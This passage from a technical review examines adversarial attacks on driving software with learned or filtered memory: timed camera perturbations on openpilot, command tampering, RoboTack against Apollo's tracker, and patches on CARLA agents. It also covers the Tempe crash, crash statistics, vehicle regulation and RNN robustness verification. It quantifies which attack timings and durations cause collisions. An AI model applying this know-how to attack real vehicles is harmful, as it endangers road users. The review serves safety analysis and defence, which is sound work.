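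Part of that control system has also changed since then. At the time, a separate optimiser worked out the steering from the detected lanes. Comma.ai removed it from steering control in *openpilot 0.10*, and the network now plans the path itself.

### Cruise control at chosen and random times

The attack on adaptive cruise control by Zhou and colleagues, which reuses each frame's perturbation as the starting point for the next, is better evidence about timing. They attacked openpilot 0.8.9 in the CARLA simulator, making the car ahead seem further away than it was so that the attacked car would speed up. The attack began only when the gap was already short and closing. They ran each combination of timing and perturbation 1,000 times, with no emergency braking and no human driver:

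| Start and duration | Perturbation | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by context | Their optimised method | 100% |
| Chosen by context | A version of PGD, cut short to run in real time | 53.4% |
| Chosen by context | Random | 0.7% |
| Random | Their optimised method | 3.5% |

Attacks succeeded only when both the timing and the perturbation were good. Badly timed attacks often failed because making the car ahead look further away does nothing if it is already far off.

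The gap between 100% and 3.5% may still reflect duration as well as timing, because the random attacks varied in both start time and length, and none lasted longer than 2.5 seconds. Some may have started at a good moment but ended too soon. Attacks with random start times but the same durations as the context-chosen attacks would have separated the two effects.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the context-chosen attack with limits on the car's commands and a simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds. The attack caused collisions in 82.6% of runs when emergency braking was off or relied on the same altered images. The figure fell to 48.7% when emergency braking used unaltered images from its own camera. A simulated driver attentive enough to notice even faint changes in the images prevented every collision.

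This version of openpilot predates the move to a fixed window, so it almost certainly had a GRU. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss the GRU, but one of their experiments on a real Lexus came close to measuring its effect. While the car was driving, they ran two copies of the network at once, one on the clean images and the other on the altered ones. The attacked copy overestimated the distance to the car ahead by 15.3 metres on average. If they had stopped altering the images partway through and kept both copies running, they could have measured how long the error stayed in memory by timing how long the two predictions took to converge.

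### Unsafe commands at chosen times

An earlier experiment leaves perception out altogether. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, altered openpilot's commands to the accelerator, brakes and steering after the software had issued them. The simulated car approached slower traffic at 60 mph with an alert driver on board. A hazard meant following too closely, leaving the lane, or stopping with nothing ahead. They compared several ways of choosing when to interfere:

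| Start | Duration | Commands | Hazards | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Fixed | 39.8% | 22.9% |
| Random | Longest in the random range | Fixed | 53.5% | 35.8% |
| Chosen by context | Random | Fixed | 26.9% | 23.1% |
| Chosen by context | Chosen by context | Fixed | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| Chosen by context | Chosen by context | Adjusted to avoid alarms | 83.4% | 44.5% |

With random durations, choosing the start by context caused fewer hazards than choosing it at random. This may be because the context rule starts the attack as soon as a situation becomes risky, and a short attack can end before the risk turns into harm. When context also determined the duration, the share of hazards almost tripled. In the last row, adjusting the commands caused more hazards but fewer accidents, so which attack was most successful depends on whether one counts hazards or accidents.

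For attacks that made the car accelerate, Zhou and colleagues also plotted the outcome against the attack's start time and duration. In the example they show, attacks that started before about 24 seconds into the drive caused no hazard, however long they lasted. After that, a long enough attack did. This identifies a dangerous moment in the drive but not critical time steps in a network, since the attack never touched the network's input.

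When the attacks were not adjusted to avoid alarms, the simulated driver prevented 83.3% of the hazards from acceleration but none of those from steering alone. The steering hazards occurred within about 1.6 seconds on average. Braking to avoid one hazard could also cause another, and two thirds of the acceleration runs ended in a new hazard after the driver stepped in.

### RoboTack and the memory of a tracker

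RoboTack, which Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) introduced in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, attacks a memory directly, though not a learned one. It alters the camera images that reach Apollo so that the software misjudges where another vehicle or a pedestrian is going. Apollo follows each object with a Kalman filter, which predicts the object's next position and then corrects the prediction using the latest detection. In the simplest case, with a single number for the position, the update is

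$$\hat{x}_t = \bar{x}_t + K\,(z_t - \bar{x}_t)$$

where $\bar{x}_t$ is the prediction, $z_t$ the detection and $K$ the gain, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the filter trusts the new detection. If the old estimate was wrong by some amount, a clean detection leaves $1-K$ of that error, so $1-K$ plays the same part as an LSTM's forget gate.

Take a gain of 0.2 and a detector that places a pedestrian half a metre too far to one side. After one such frame, the estimate is off by 0.1 metres. After 14 in a row it is off by 0.48 metres. Once the detections are accurate again, about half of the error is gone in three frames and almost 90% in ten. (A real tracker also estimates speed, and an error in the speed keeps moving the predicted position.)

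The filter smooths out noise well when errors fall equally on both sides, but it cannot average away errors that all point the same way. Jha and colleagues exploit this with errors that can each be small enough to pass for ordinary noise. They describe the tracker and the combination of several sensors as a natural defence against most attacks on object detectors, since a wrong detection in a frame or two has little effect on the estimated path.

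A small neural network decides when to start and how long to continue, based on the distances, speeds and accelerations involved. In about 2,000 simulated runs, the outcomes were:

| Attack | Forced emergency braking | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTack | 75.2% (640 of 851 runs) | 52.6% (299 of 568 runs) |
| Random object, time and duration | 2.3% (3 of 131 runs) | None |

The random attacks differ from RoboTack in which target they choose as well as when they strike, so the gap between the rows overstates the effect of timing. The simulator also stopped whenever the car came within four metres of an obstacle, and Jha and colleagues set their safety limit to match, so some of the runs counted as accidents may have ended just before contact.

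The attack needed 14 consecutive frames to cause an accident with a pedestrian and 48 to cause one with a vehicle. Jha and colleagues attribute the difference to Apollo's weaker detection of pedestrians. Attacking a single critical frame would have had little effect on this tracker, but the result is evidence that a sustained run of small errors can corrupt a driving system's memory at a dangerous moment.

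Attacks on trajectory prediction target the next stage, the software that uses other road users' recent positions to predict where they will go. In a case reproduced on Apollo 6.0, a wrong forecast made the car brake hard. A forecast can be wrong even when every stored position is accurate, for instance if another driver really follows an unusual path. The error then comes from how the predictor uses those positions, and resetting its memory would remove correct information.

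### When other modules overrule the network

A wrong output from a network does not always change how the car drives. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on three driving agents from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving in simulation. They placed adversarial patches in the simulated streets and left each agent's code as its developers had submitted it. The attacker knew the weights of the network that processes the camera images, but could not alter the GPS signal or any other part of the agent.

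The patches were designed either to stop the car or to steer it out of its lane. Attacks that stopped the car often worked on more than one agent, but steering attacks were harder. Some patches changed the network's predicted path but not the steering command, because other modules overrode the prediction.

Two of the agents, NEAT and TCP, predict a list of points for the car to drive through. A PID controller then turns these into steering and throttle commands. It reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing, so an abrupt change in one prediction need not produce an equally abrupt change in steering. NEAT and TCP also compare the direction of the predicted points with the direction of the next GPS target on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent ignores the network and steers towards the target.

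This is a serious objection to any study that measures only the network's output, including the open-loop steering experiment on Udacity video. An attacker may corrupt an LSTM's state for several seconds and cause large steering errors, but the car may still follow its route because a rule that does not depend on the camera takes over. Wong and colleagues' result is also more realistic in one respect than many of the successful attacks, because they did not build or modify the system they attacked.

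However, a GPS rule helps only against errors large enough to trigger it. In the road-patch study, a drift of 0.735 metres was enough to leave a highway lane. A car that drifts that far over the next 20 metres is only about two degrees off course, which a rule loose enough to permit normal driving might allow. Comparing directions also does not catch a car that stops where it should not. Citing earlier research, Wong and colleagues note that the rules can cause mistakes even when nobody is attacking.

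The agents were also competition entries from 2023 or earlier, and as far as Wong and colleagues know, nobody uses them in real vehicles. In the road-patch study, Openpilot's steering limit slowed the attack without stopping it, and its lane-departure warning did not go off because it relied on the same wrong lane lines.

Whether a rule helps therefore depends largely on where its information comes from. In the adapted openpilot of Gao and colleagues, a rule limits the car's speed according to the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. When they removed it, with no attack involved, the number of simulated scenes that ended in an at-fault front collision rose from about 15 to 76, out of 433. The rule prevents many crashes, but it gets its estimate of the vehicle ahead from the same camera network as the rest of the system. An attack that made that vehicle seem further away, like the one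 on cruise control, could also make the rule fail.

### What each attack disturbed

The studies differ most in which part of the system the attacker altered and what kind of memory lay behind it:

| Study | What the attack altered | Memory in the attacked system | Test of timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues | Camera images, for as long as the patch was in view | Plain RNN or GRU | None |
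| Zhou and colleagues, cruise control | Camera images, over a chosen stretch | Almost certainly a GRU | Chosen against random start and duration |
| Zhou and colleagues, driver assistance | Commands to the pedals and steering | Bypassed | Start and duration varied separately |
| Jha and colleagues | Camera images, over a chosen stretch | Kalman filter | Chosen against random object, start and duration |
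| Wong and colleagues | Camera images, while the patch was in view | Not part of the comparison | None |

None of these experiments altered a single frame and then measured how long the error persisted in a learned memory. The evidence that timing matters is much stronger, but it concerns the traffic situation and would hold even for a car with no memory. The relevant factors are how close the next car is and how long the attack has to last before the driver or the brakes can no longer prevent a collision.

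The change in openpilot's design makes the missing experiment less urgent for that system. Its window is about two seconds long, so any damage that lasts longer has to come from something else, such as the car's position, its speed or a record kept by another module. For a system that still carries a recurrent state through the whole drive, how long that state can prolong the damage is unknown until somebody measures it.

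## From a false memory to a crash: the safety argument step by step

None of the experiments so far traced a crash to a false memory, so the case that this could happen has to draw on separate results. It needs five premises:

1. The car's behaviour depends on a learned memory.
2. An attacker can alter the input at the chosen time.
3. The false state lasts long enough to matter.
4. Controllers, other sensors and safety checks do not cancel the error.
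5. Harm comes before a human or a fallback system acts.

An attacker cannot choose the kind of memory the car has, but can wait for a moment when several of the five premises hold at once, as in the timed cruise-control attack on openpilot. Multiplying the premises' probabilities as if they were independent is therefore a poor way to estimate the risk. If each premise held half the time, that calculation would have all five holding together in about 3% of cases.

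### Which cars have a memory worth attacking

Openpilot has already given up its recurrent state, and outsiders cannot check whether most other cars have one.

The car's driving must also depend on its memory. If it drives just as well after its hidden state is reset, corrupting that state will achieve little. This dependence is doubtful for steering, since the lane lines are visible in almost every frame and adding an LSTM to a steering network has sometimes improved it only marginally. It is more plausible for things that have left the camera's view, such as a speed-limit sign or a pedestrian who has walked behind a parked van.

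### Reaching the input at the right moment

An attacker can alter a camera's images from inside the car or from the road. Most of the precisely timed attacks on camera images made the strong assumption that malicious software could already read and change them. Someone with that much access might also be able to send false commands to the steering or brakes, as one of the openpilot experiments did, and would then not need to corrupt the network's memory. Altering the images may still be useful to an attacker, because a car may guard its control commands better than its camera feed, and a slightly altered image is harder to notice than a forged command. How far this is true depends on the car.

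An attacker who places an object on the road needs no access to the car, but has much less control over timing. If the car is travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) and its camera can detect a patch from 50 metres away down to 10 metres, the patch stays in view for 1.6 seconds, or 32 frames at 20 frames a second. Because the patch renews the error in every frame, the network's memory hardly needs to preserve it. So the attacks that are easiest to carry out tend to rely least on propagation.

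### How long a false memory has to last

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres of space on each side. At 25 metres a second, a heading error of 1 degree moves the car sideways by 0.44 metres a second, so it reaches the lane line in about two seconds, or roughly 40 frames.

If the attacker altered only the first of those frames, the other 39 would be clean, and they would show the car drifting. A false memory therefore has to outweigh fresh evidence as well as survive. A simple model gives an idea of how hard this is. Suppose the false memory shifts the network's estimate of the lane centre by $b$ metres, the shift fades over time, and the car steers towards the estimated centre:

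$$\frac{dy}{dt} = k\,(b - y), \qquad b = b_0\, e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $y$ is how far the car has really moved sideways, $k$ sets how quickly it closes a gap, and $\tau$ is the time in which the false shift falls to 37% of its first value $b_0$. The car first follows the false estimate and then returns as the estimate recovers. Its largest movement is

$$y_{\max} = b_0\, \kappa^{-1/(\kappa - 1)}, \qquad \kappa = k\tau$$

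for any $\kappa$ other than 1. If the car closes about 63% of a gap in one second ($k = 1$) and the memory fades at the rate of a constant forget gate, the results at 20 frames a second are:

| Forget gate | Largest movement, as a share of the first shift | When it occurs | First shift needed to move the car 0.9 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 second | 2.5 metres |
| 0.99 | 67% | 2 seconds | 1.3 metres |
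| 0.999 | 92% | 4 seconds | 1.0 metre |

With a gate of 0.95, one frame would have to misplace the lane centre by more than half the width of the lane, but with a gate of 0.999, an error of about a metre would be enough. The model leaves out the time a car needs to turn, which favours the attacker. It also adds the full false shift to whatever the clean frames show, whereas a network that gave more weight to the newest frame would recover sooner.

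None of the experiments described so far shows where a real driving network would fall in this table. The steering clips that Joe and colleagues attacked were shorter than every time to the peak in the table, and the tests of recovery in games and mazes gave mixed results. For openpilot, there is at least an upper limit on how long an altered frame stays in memory, because it leaves the two-second window just as a car with a 1-degree heading error would reach the line.

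### What limits on steering can stop

A heading error has to come from the steering. If a false memory adds a constant error $\omega$ to the rate at which the car turns, the sideways distance grows with the square of time:

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\, v\, \omega\, t^2$$

where $v$ is the speed. To cover 0.9 metres in two seconds at 25 metres a second, the car has to turn by only about 1 degree per second. For a typical car that means moving the steering wheel by two or three degrees. The limit in the openpilot version that Sato and colleagues attacked, 1.25 degrees per frame, would allow this within two or three frames.

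Steering as hard as that limit permitted would be quicker. The cubic formula from the road-patch study, scaled up from 20 to 25 metres a second, gives a sideways shift of about $0.16\,n^3$ millimetres after $n$ frames, so the car would move 0.9 metres in 18 frames. By then, however, its sideways acceleration would be nearly 7 m/s², about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. Everyone on board would notice that, and a check on sideways acceleration would trigger well before. The two-second drift produces only 0.45 m/s², which is within the range of ordinary lane keeping on a gentle bend.

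Limits on the steering therefore push an attacker towards slower errors, which require a longer-lasting false memory and give other systems more time to respond.

Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can also help, because altering a camera image does not change what they receive. Emergency braking with its own unaltered camera gave similar protection in only some runs of the cruise-control experiment. The protection disappears if the software combines the sensors badly, as the Tempe crash described below shows.

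### Would a driver notice a slow drift?

Most studies of how quickly drivers take over begin with an alarm. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) review 100 articles on the subject. They measure takeover time from the car's request until the driver's first deliberate input, usually steering by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. In one analysis of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, with means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a car that allows only the average time will leave many people too little.

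Software with a false memory detects no problem that would trigger an alarm. Even without an attack, the alarm can come very late. In the real-vehicle tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before drifting out of their lanes.

The closest human data to a slow, unannounced drift come from Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*. Drivers in a simulator supervised an automated car on a bend. Partway through each 15-second trial, the software added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, with no warning, and the driver pulled a paddle to take over. If $F$ is the time in seconds the car would have taken to leave the road by itself, the average driver took over after about

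$$0.64\,F - 0.33 \text{ seconds}$$

Drivers reacted more slowly to gentler failures but still had more time left when they took over. They then took another 0.64 seconds on average to reach their largest steering correction.

These figures apply roughly to the motorway example. Mole and colleagues treated the car as a single point, so their $F$ runs until the middle of the car reaches the line. Under a constant turning error, the middle takes 1.41 times as long to reach the line as the side does.

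| Side of the car reaches the line after | Frames at 20 a second | Sideways acceleration | Average driver takes over after | Time left before the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 40 | 0.45 m/s² | 1.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 80 | 0.11 m/s² | 3.3 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 120 | 0.05 m/s² | 5.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

Tripling the length of the drift adds only 0.4 seconds to the time left at takeover. In the two-second case, the average driver would probably cross the line before the correction took full effect.

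Crossing a line does not necessarily cause a crash, however. A car of the same width in the middle of the next lane would be 1.8 metres away, and the two-second drift would take 2.8 seconds to cover that distance. The average driver would then have 1.3 seconds left after taking over, which is probably enough to avoid a collision. Responses varied by about 30% of the average margin, so roughly one in 40 would leave about half a second or less. Most of this variation was between trials by the same person, so choosing careful drivers would not remove it.

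These conditions were favourable because the participants knew that their only job was to catch failures, and every trial contained some error, though sometimes a negligible one. When they also had to listen for target letters, their margin shrank by about 0.1 seconds and their steering corrections by about 12%. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, another simulator study, reaches the harsher conclusion that drivers are generally unsuitable for monitoring partial automation if they must recognise the danger unaided.

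At lower speeds everyone has more time. At 25 mph, a 1-degree heading error takes 4.6 seconds to use up the same 0.9 metres.

### False braking and missed braking

Suppose a false memory makes the car brake suddenly at 6 m/s² for $T$ seconds and then hold its lower speed. A driver behind who reacts 1.5 seconds later and brakes equally hard loses $6T \times 1.5 = 9T$ metres of the gap. With a gap of 25 metres, the false braking has to last 2.8 seconds, or 56 frames, to cause a collision. With a gap of 10 metres, 1.1 seconds is enough. Everyone in the car would notice the braking, and its driver could cancel it with the accelerator.

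Failing to brake is worse, because the car carries on as before and its occupants feel nothing unusual at first. A car travelling at 25 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 45 metres to stop. If it loses track of an obstacle for one second, or 20 frames, and brakes that much later, it is still travelling at 67 km/h when it reaches the point where it should have stopped. This failure requires the network's memory to lose a real obstacle rather than keep a false one.

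### Tempe, 2018: a crash without an attacker

A fatal crash shows what can happen when driving software loses its record of a moving person. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

The car's software tracked each object it detected and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". To predict where an object would go, it used the object's previous positions together with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and then changed its classification again and again:

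| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
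| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's way |

Each change reset the software to the state it would be in if it had just detected the object. The first reset happened when the lidar detected an object that the radar had already picked up and the software treated it as new, so adding a sensor did not protect the memory in this case.

The software had other faults besides the lost history. Even when a classification lasted, it predicted that the object would follow the lane. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

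Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, held back its braking for one second to guard against false alarms. The car covered about 19 metres in that second. The software also would not brake at full strength just to soften a collision it could no longer avoid. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations, Volvo's system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have avoided her less often.

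The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman.

The case is clearly limited as evidence about adversarial attacks. There was no attacker, and the NTSB describes the tracking history as a list of past positions governed by a rule, not as the state of a recurrent network. No false memory persisted either. Instead, the software kept losing the tracking history until it was too late. But the case supports the last two premises, since it happened on a public road to a car with several kinds of sensor and a human supervisor. It also shows that erasing a memory can be enough. An attack that made the classifier switch back and forth would have had the same effect on this software without altering the stored positions.

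After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to apply the maximum braking it allows even when braking can only reduce the force of a collision.

### Setting the risk beside crash rates

Driverless cars now have a good record in ordinary traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports Waymo's own figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Bryan Reimer of MIT cautions that the software and vehicles keep changing, so many of those miles may have been driven by a system different from today's.

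An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found a similar result. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. For all police-reported crashes, the rate was 35% lower in San Francisco, 76% lower in Phoenix and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Slower traffic makes injuries less likely whoever is driving, and Jacobs reports in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 mph, against 8% for human drivers.

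This is good evidence that accidental errors, including bad frames that reach a memory by chance, seldom lead to injuries on these roads, but it is weak evidence about deliberate attacks. A crash rate is an average over all miles, and an attacker can choose where and when to act. The rate that Jacobs gives, 1.28 crashes per million miles, comes to about 64 crashes in the whole study, and one or two deliberate crashes among them would barely change it. To find those, an investigator would need to examine each crash using its sensor recordings. Researchers carried out all the attacks described in the earlier sections, using simulators, recordings or vehicles under their own control.

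A good average safety record can hide a particular weakness, as Waymo's did on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three entered a construction closure. A similar problem in May had already led to changes, but the department said the cars kept entering construction zones afterwards. Waymo says nobody was hurt. An attacker who found a weakness that recurred as reliably would have less need to time an attack precisely.

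The record also comes from only one company's driverless service. It is weak evidence about driver-assistance systems in private cars, where the driver has to take over if the system fails and the figures on slow drift apply.

### What the rules ask manufacturers to test

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity in the countries that apply it, including those in the European Union. *UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires a manufacturer to run a certified system for managing cyber risks and to carry out an exhaustive risk assessment for each vehicle type. The assessment must cover the threats listed in an annex and any other relevant ones, and consider how the vehicle's parts interact. The manufacturer must also test its protections before approval, monitor vehicles for attacks afterwards, and log data that would help analyse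 an attack.

The approval authority then tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the documented protections, concentrating on the risks that the assessment rated high. These general clauses do not specify how an attack should proceed over time. If the manufacturer has identified corrupted memory as a serious risk, the procedure would be well suited to a test in which the perturbation stops partway and the authority observes the rest of the drive. Otherwise, the authority has less reason to test for corrupted memory.

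A rule written specifically for automated driving was close but not yet in force at the end of 2026. A UN forum approved the first global regulations on the subject in June (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) sent the binding version, draft Regulation 185, to member countries on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027.

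Draft Regulation 185 relies on a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers will have to support it with simulation, track tests and road tests, address cybersecurity, and report serious events once the cars are in use. According to a session report reproduced with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the drafters chose to rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

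This approach has an advantage while researchers still understand the threat poorly, because a fixed test written in 2026 might be the wrong one. But nobody has to examine propagation unless the manufacturer or an auditor thinks of it. The five premises would make a reasonable outline for the part of a safety case that covers propagation. A manufacturer could show, for example, that the network's memory clears within half a second, or that an independent brake works whatever the memory contains.

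The United States takes part in the UN work, but the version it has signed up to is a template with no legal force until a country writes its own rule. According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force as of May 2026.

Manufacturers also work to industry standards. ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot handle the situation, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. An adversarial frame falls partly under each, because someone causes it on purpose but every component works as built. A company that assigns these subjects to separate teams could easily end up with no team responsible for adversarial frames.

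Reporting rules have a similar gap. A proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers report any cybersecurity threat they find that affects a safety-relevant electronic control unit, one of the car's onboard computers. Malicious software that rewrites camera frames would clearly qualify, but a manufacturer might record a crash caused by a patch on the road as an ordinary perception error, because the patch leaves the car's computers intact.

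## Defences and proofs of robustness for recurrent networks

Some defences keep false information from lasting in a network's memory, while others limit how a wrong output can affect the car at a dangerous moment. A mathematical proof of robustness is stronger than a successful test because it covers every perturbation within the budget, including those from attacks not yet invented.

### Passing bounds from step to step

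To prove that a network is robust, a verifier works with ranges instead of single numbers. It starts with every input the attacker could produce and calculates a range containing every hidden state that could follow at step 1. From that it calculates a range for step 2, and so on up to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for any other label, no attack within the budget can change the label. If the score ranges overlap, either an attack exists or the ranges are too wide.

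In a recurrent network, the ranges tend to become too wide because each step starts from ranges that the previous step already made too wide. Suppose a hidden state has two entries and every step rotates it by 45 degrees. Rotation doesn't change the size of a disturbance, so a disturbance of up to 0.01 in each entry never moves either entry by more than about 0.014. But a verifier that keeps a separate range for each entry ignores how the two vary together, so its ranges grow by 41% at every step. After ten steps it can guarantee only that each entry is within 0.32 of its clean value, and after 20 steps within about 10.

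Zonotopes avoid this problem. A zonotope describes all the possible states at once as

$$h = \alpha_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i e_i, \qquad -1 \le e_i \le 1$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the centre and each vector $\alpha_i$ is one direction in which the state may vary. The entries share the same $e_i$, so a rotation introduces no error. Curved functions such as tanh still do. The verifier has to enclose the curve between two straight lines, and it treats everything between the lines as possible. In an LSTM it must also enclose products such as $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, which form a curved surface, between two planes.

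*RNN-Guard* narrows the ranges by keeping two zonotopes and using only their overlap. For a 32-unit LSTM that classified film reviews, this raised the share of certified reviews from 6.8% to 14.8% in about the same time.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, improve the planes. An older verifier, Prover, fits the upper and lower planes separately. Their verifier, DeepPrism, fits both together so that the prism-shaped space between them has a small volume and surface area. They tested it on LSTMs that read a handwritten digit in a few frames, with a budget of 0.012 per input value:

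| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | Certified by RNN-Guard | By Prover | By DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40% | 45% | 83% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20% | 25% | 59% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62% | 86% | 93% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7% | 14% | 53% |

DeepPrism was better in every configuration, but the share of inputs it certified still fell by 30 percentage points when the number of frames rose from four to seven. It can recover some of the loss by dividing each surface into pieces and fitting planes to each. For a two-layer network at a budget of 0.020, it certified 18% of digits with two triangular pieces and 64% with 16 rectangles, which took just under three times as long.

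### Splitting selected neurons

Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, concentrate the extra computation on a few influential neurons. Their simplest case is the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a neuron's input lies between −0.04 and 0.09, the verifier has to enclose ReLU's bent graph between two straight lines, which are 0.028 apart. Splitting the range at zero removes this error because ReLU is straight on each side, but the verifier must then prove both cases.

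In the worked example, the proof first fails because the correct label is only guaranteed to score at least 0.18, while a rival label could score up to 0.21. Splitting one neuron into two cases raises the correct label's minimum to 0.23 in one case and 0.27 in the other, and lowers the rival's maximum to 0.19 and 0.17 respectively, so the proof succeeds.

Each split can double the number of cases. Lin and Hong therefore rank neurons by their influence on the output, keep the top five, and split the earliest of these first, because an early error passes through more steps.

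To measure the gain, they raised the budget in steps of 0.001 until the ordinary verifier failed on an input, then tried splitting at that budget. For plain RNNs with 64 units, splitting verified 30 to 32 of 50 images read in eight steps, but only 4 to 12 of 50 read in 32 steps. The best LSTM result was 38 of 49 images at two steps, and at seven steps splitting verified 8 to 15 of 50. Each success shows only that the provable budget rose by at least 0.001, so even the high rates may represent small gains.

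### Certificates for a few altered frames

Older verifiers for RNNs assume that the attacker alters one frame, while *RNN-Guard* assumes that the attacker alters every frame. A certificate for all frames also covers an attack on any two or three, but it is harder to obtain than a certificate that covers only attacks of that size.

The bounds that Lin and Hong use suggest a way to certify the cases in between. Their upper bound on a label's score has the form

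$$B + \epsilon \sum_{z=1}^{m} \left\| \Lambda_z U \right\|$$

Here, $U$ is the input matrix, $\Lambda_z$ carries the effect of frame $z$ through to the output, and $B$ does not depend on which perturbation the attacker chooses. Each term is an upper bound on the effect of altering one frame. Lin and Hong add up all $m$ terms, but if the attacker can alter only $k$ frames, it is enough to add the $k$ largest. Suppose that the correct label leads by 0.10 before these terms are included, and that altering each of four frames could reduce the lead by at most 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04. These add up to 0.12, which exceeds the lead, so the proof cannot rule out a successful attack on all four frames. The two largest add up to only 0.09, so no attack on two frames can succeed.

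A Lipschitz constant also bounds the effect of attacks on a few frames. It is a number $L$ such that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the Euclidean length of the change to the inputs and the initial state. If an attacker may change each pixel of a 64 by 64 image by up to 0.05, the change to one frame has a length of at most 3.2, and the change to $k$ frames has a length of at most $3.2\sqrt{k}$, so the output changes by at most $3.2L\sqrt{k}$.

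Hamelbeck and Schiffer bound $L$ for plain RNNs by convex relaxation. They assume only that the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, and find the smallest $L$ they can prove from that. To check how much this overstates the true value, they searched for the inputs to which the network was most sensitive. The proved limit was less than 1% above the worst case they found for a single step, and about 30% above it for long sequences of up to 100 steps. Ten million random pairs of inputs gave much lower sensitivities, so random testing would have made the networks look safer than they were.

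Hamelbeck and Schiffer had trained their networks to make disturbances die out, which also keeps the bounds from growing, and their task was small, predicting water levels in three connected tanks. Their excess of only 30% after 100 steps is therefore hard to compare with the other verifiers' much worse results. The more important advantage for driving is that $L$ holds for every input, whereas the label certificates hold only for the recordings that the verifier checked, which will not include a car's next drive.

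### The size of a driving network

The steering network of Eraqi and colleagues has two LSTM layers of 500 units and reads about ten frames, so it updates around 10,000 units per decision, compared with 512 for the largest LSTM in the DeepPrism table. The steering network also has a CNN in front of the LSTM, so a verifier would have to propagate bounds through both.

The budgets also differ, since Joe and colleagues attacked steering with changes of 0.05 per pixel, about four times the budget in that table. Certified rates already fall sharply between four frames and seven, so there is no reason to expect useful proofs for a whole driving network soon. A verifier might still handle a small recurrent module within a larger system, such as a planner's single LSTM layer.

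If a proof of this kind also bounded the outputs after the attack, it would cover both the immediate error and the error carried forward in the network's memory. It would not show which errors are dangerous on the road.

### Training on attacked sequences

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network during training and adjusts its weights so that it still gives the right answer. For an RNN, the developer runs FGSM or PGD over the whole unrolled sequence. Certified training instead uses a verifier and trains the network on the worst output that the verifier cannot rule out.

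*RNN-Guard* compares these methods on an LSTM with 32 units. The attacker could shift each of the numbers that represent a word in a film review by up to 0.03. The adaptive attack searched many combinations of algorithm, settings and loss function for one that worked well against the defence being tested.

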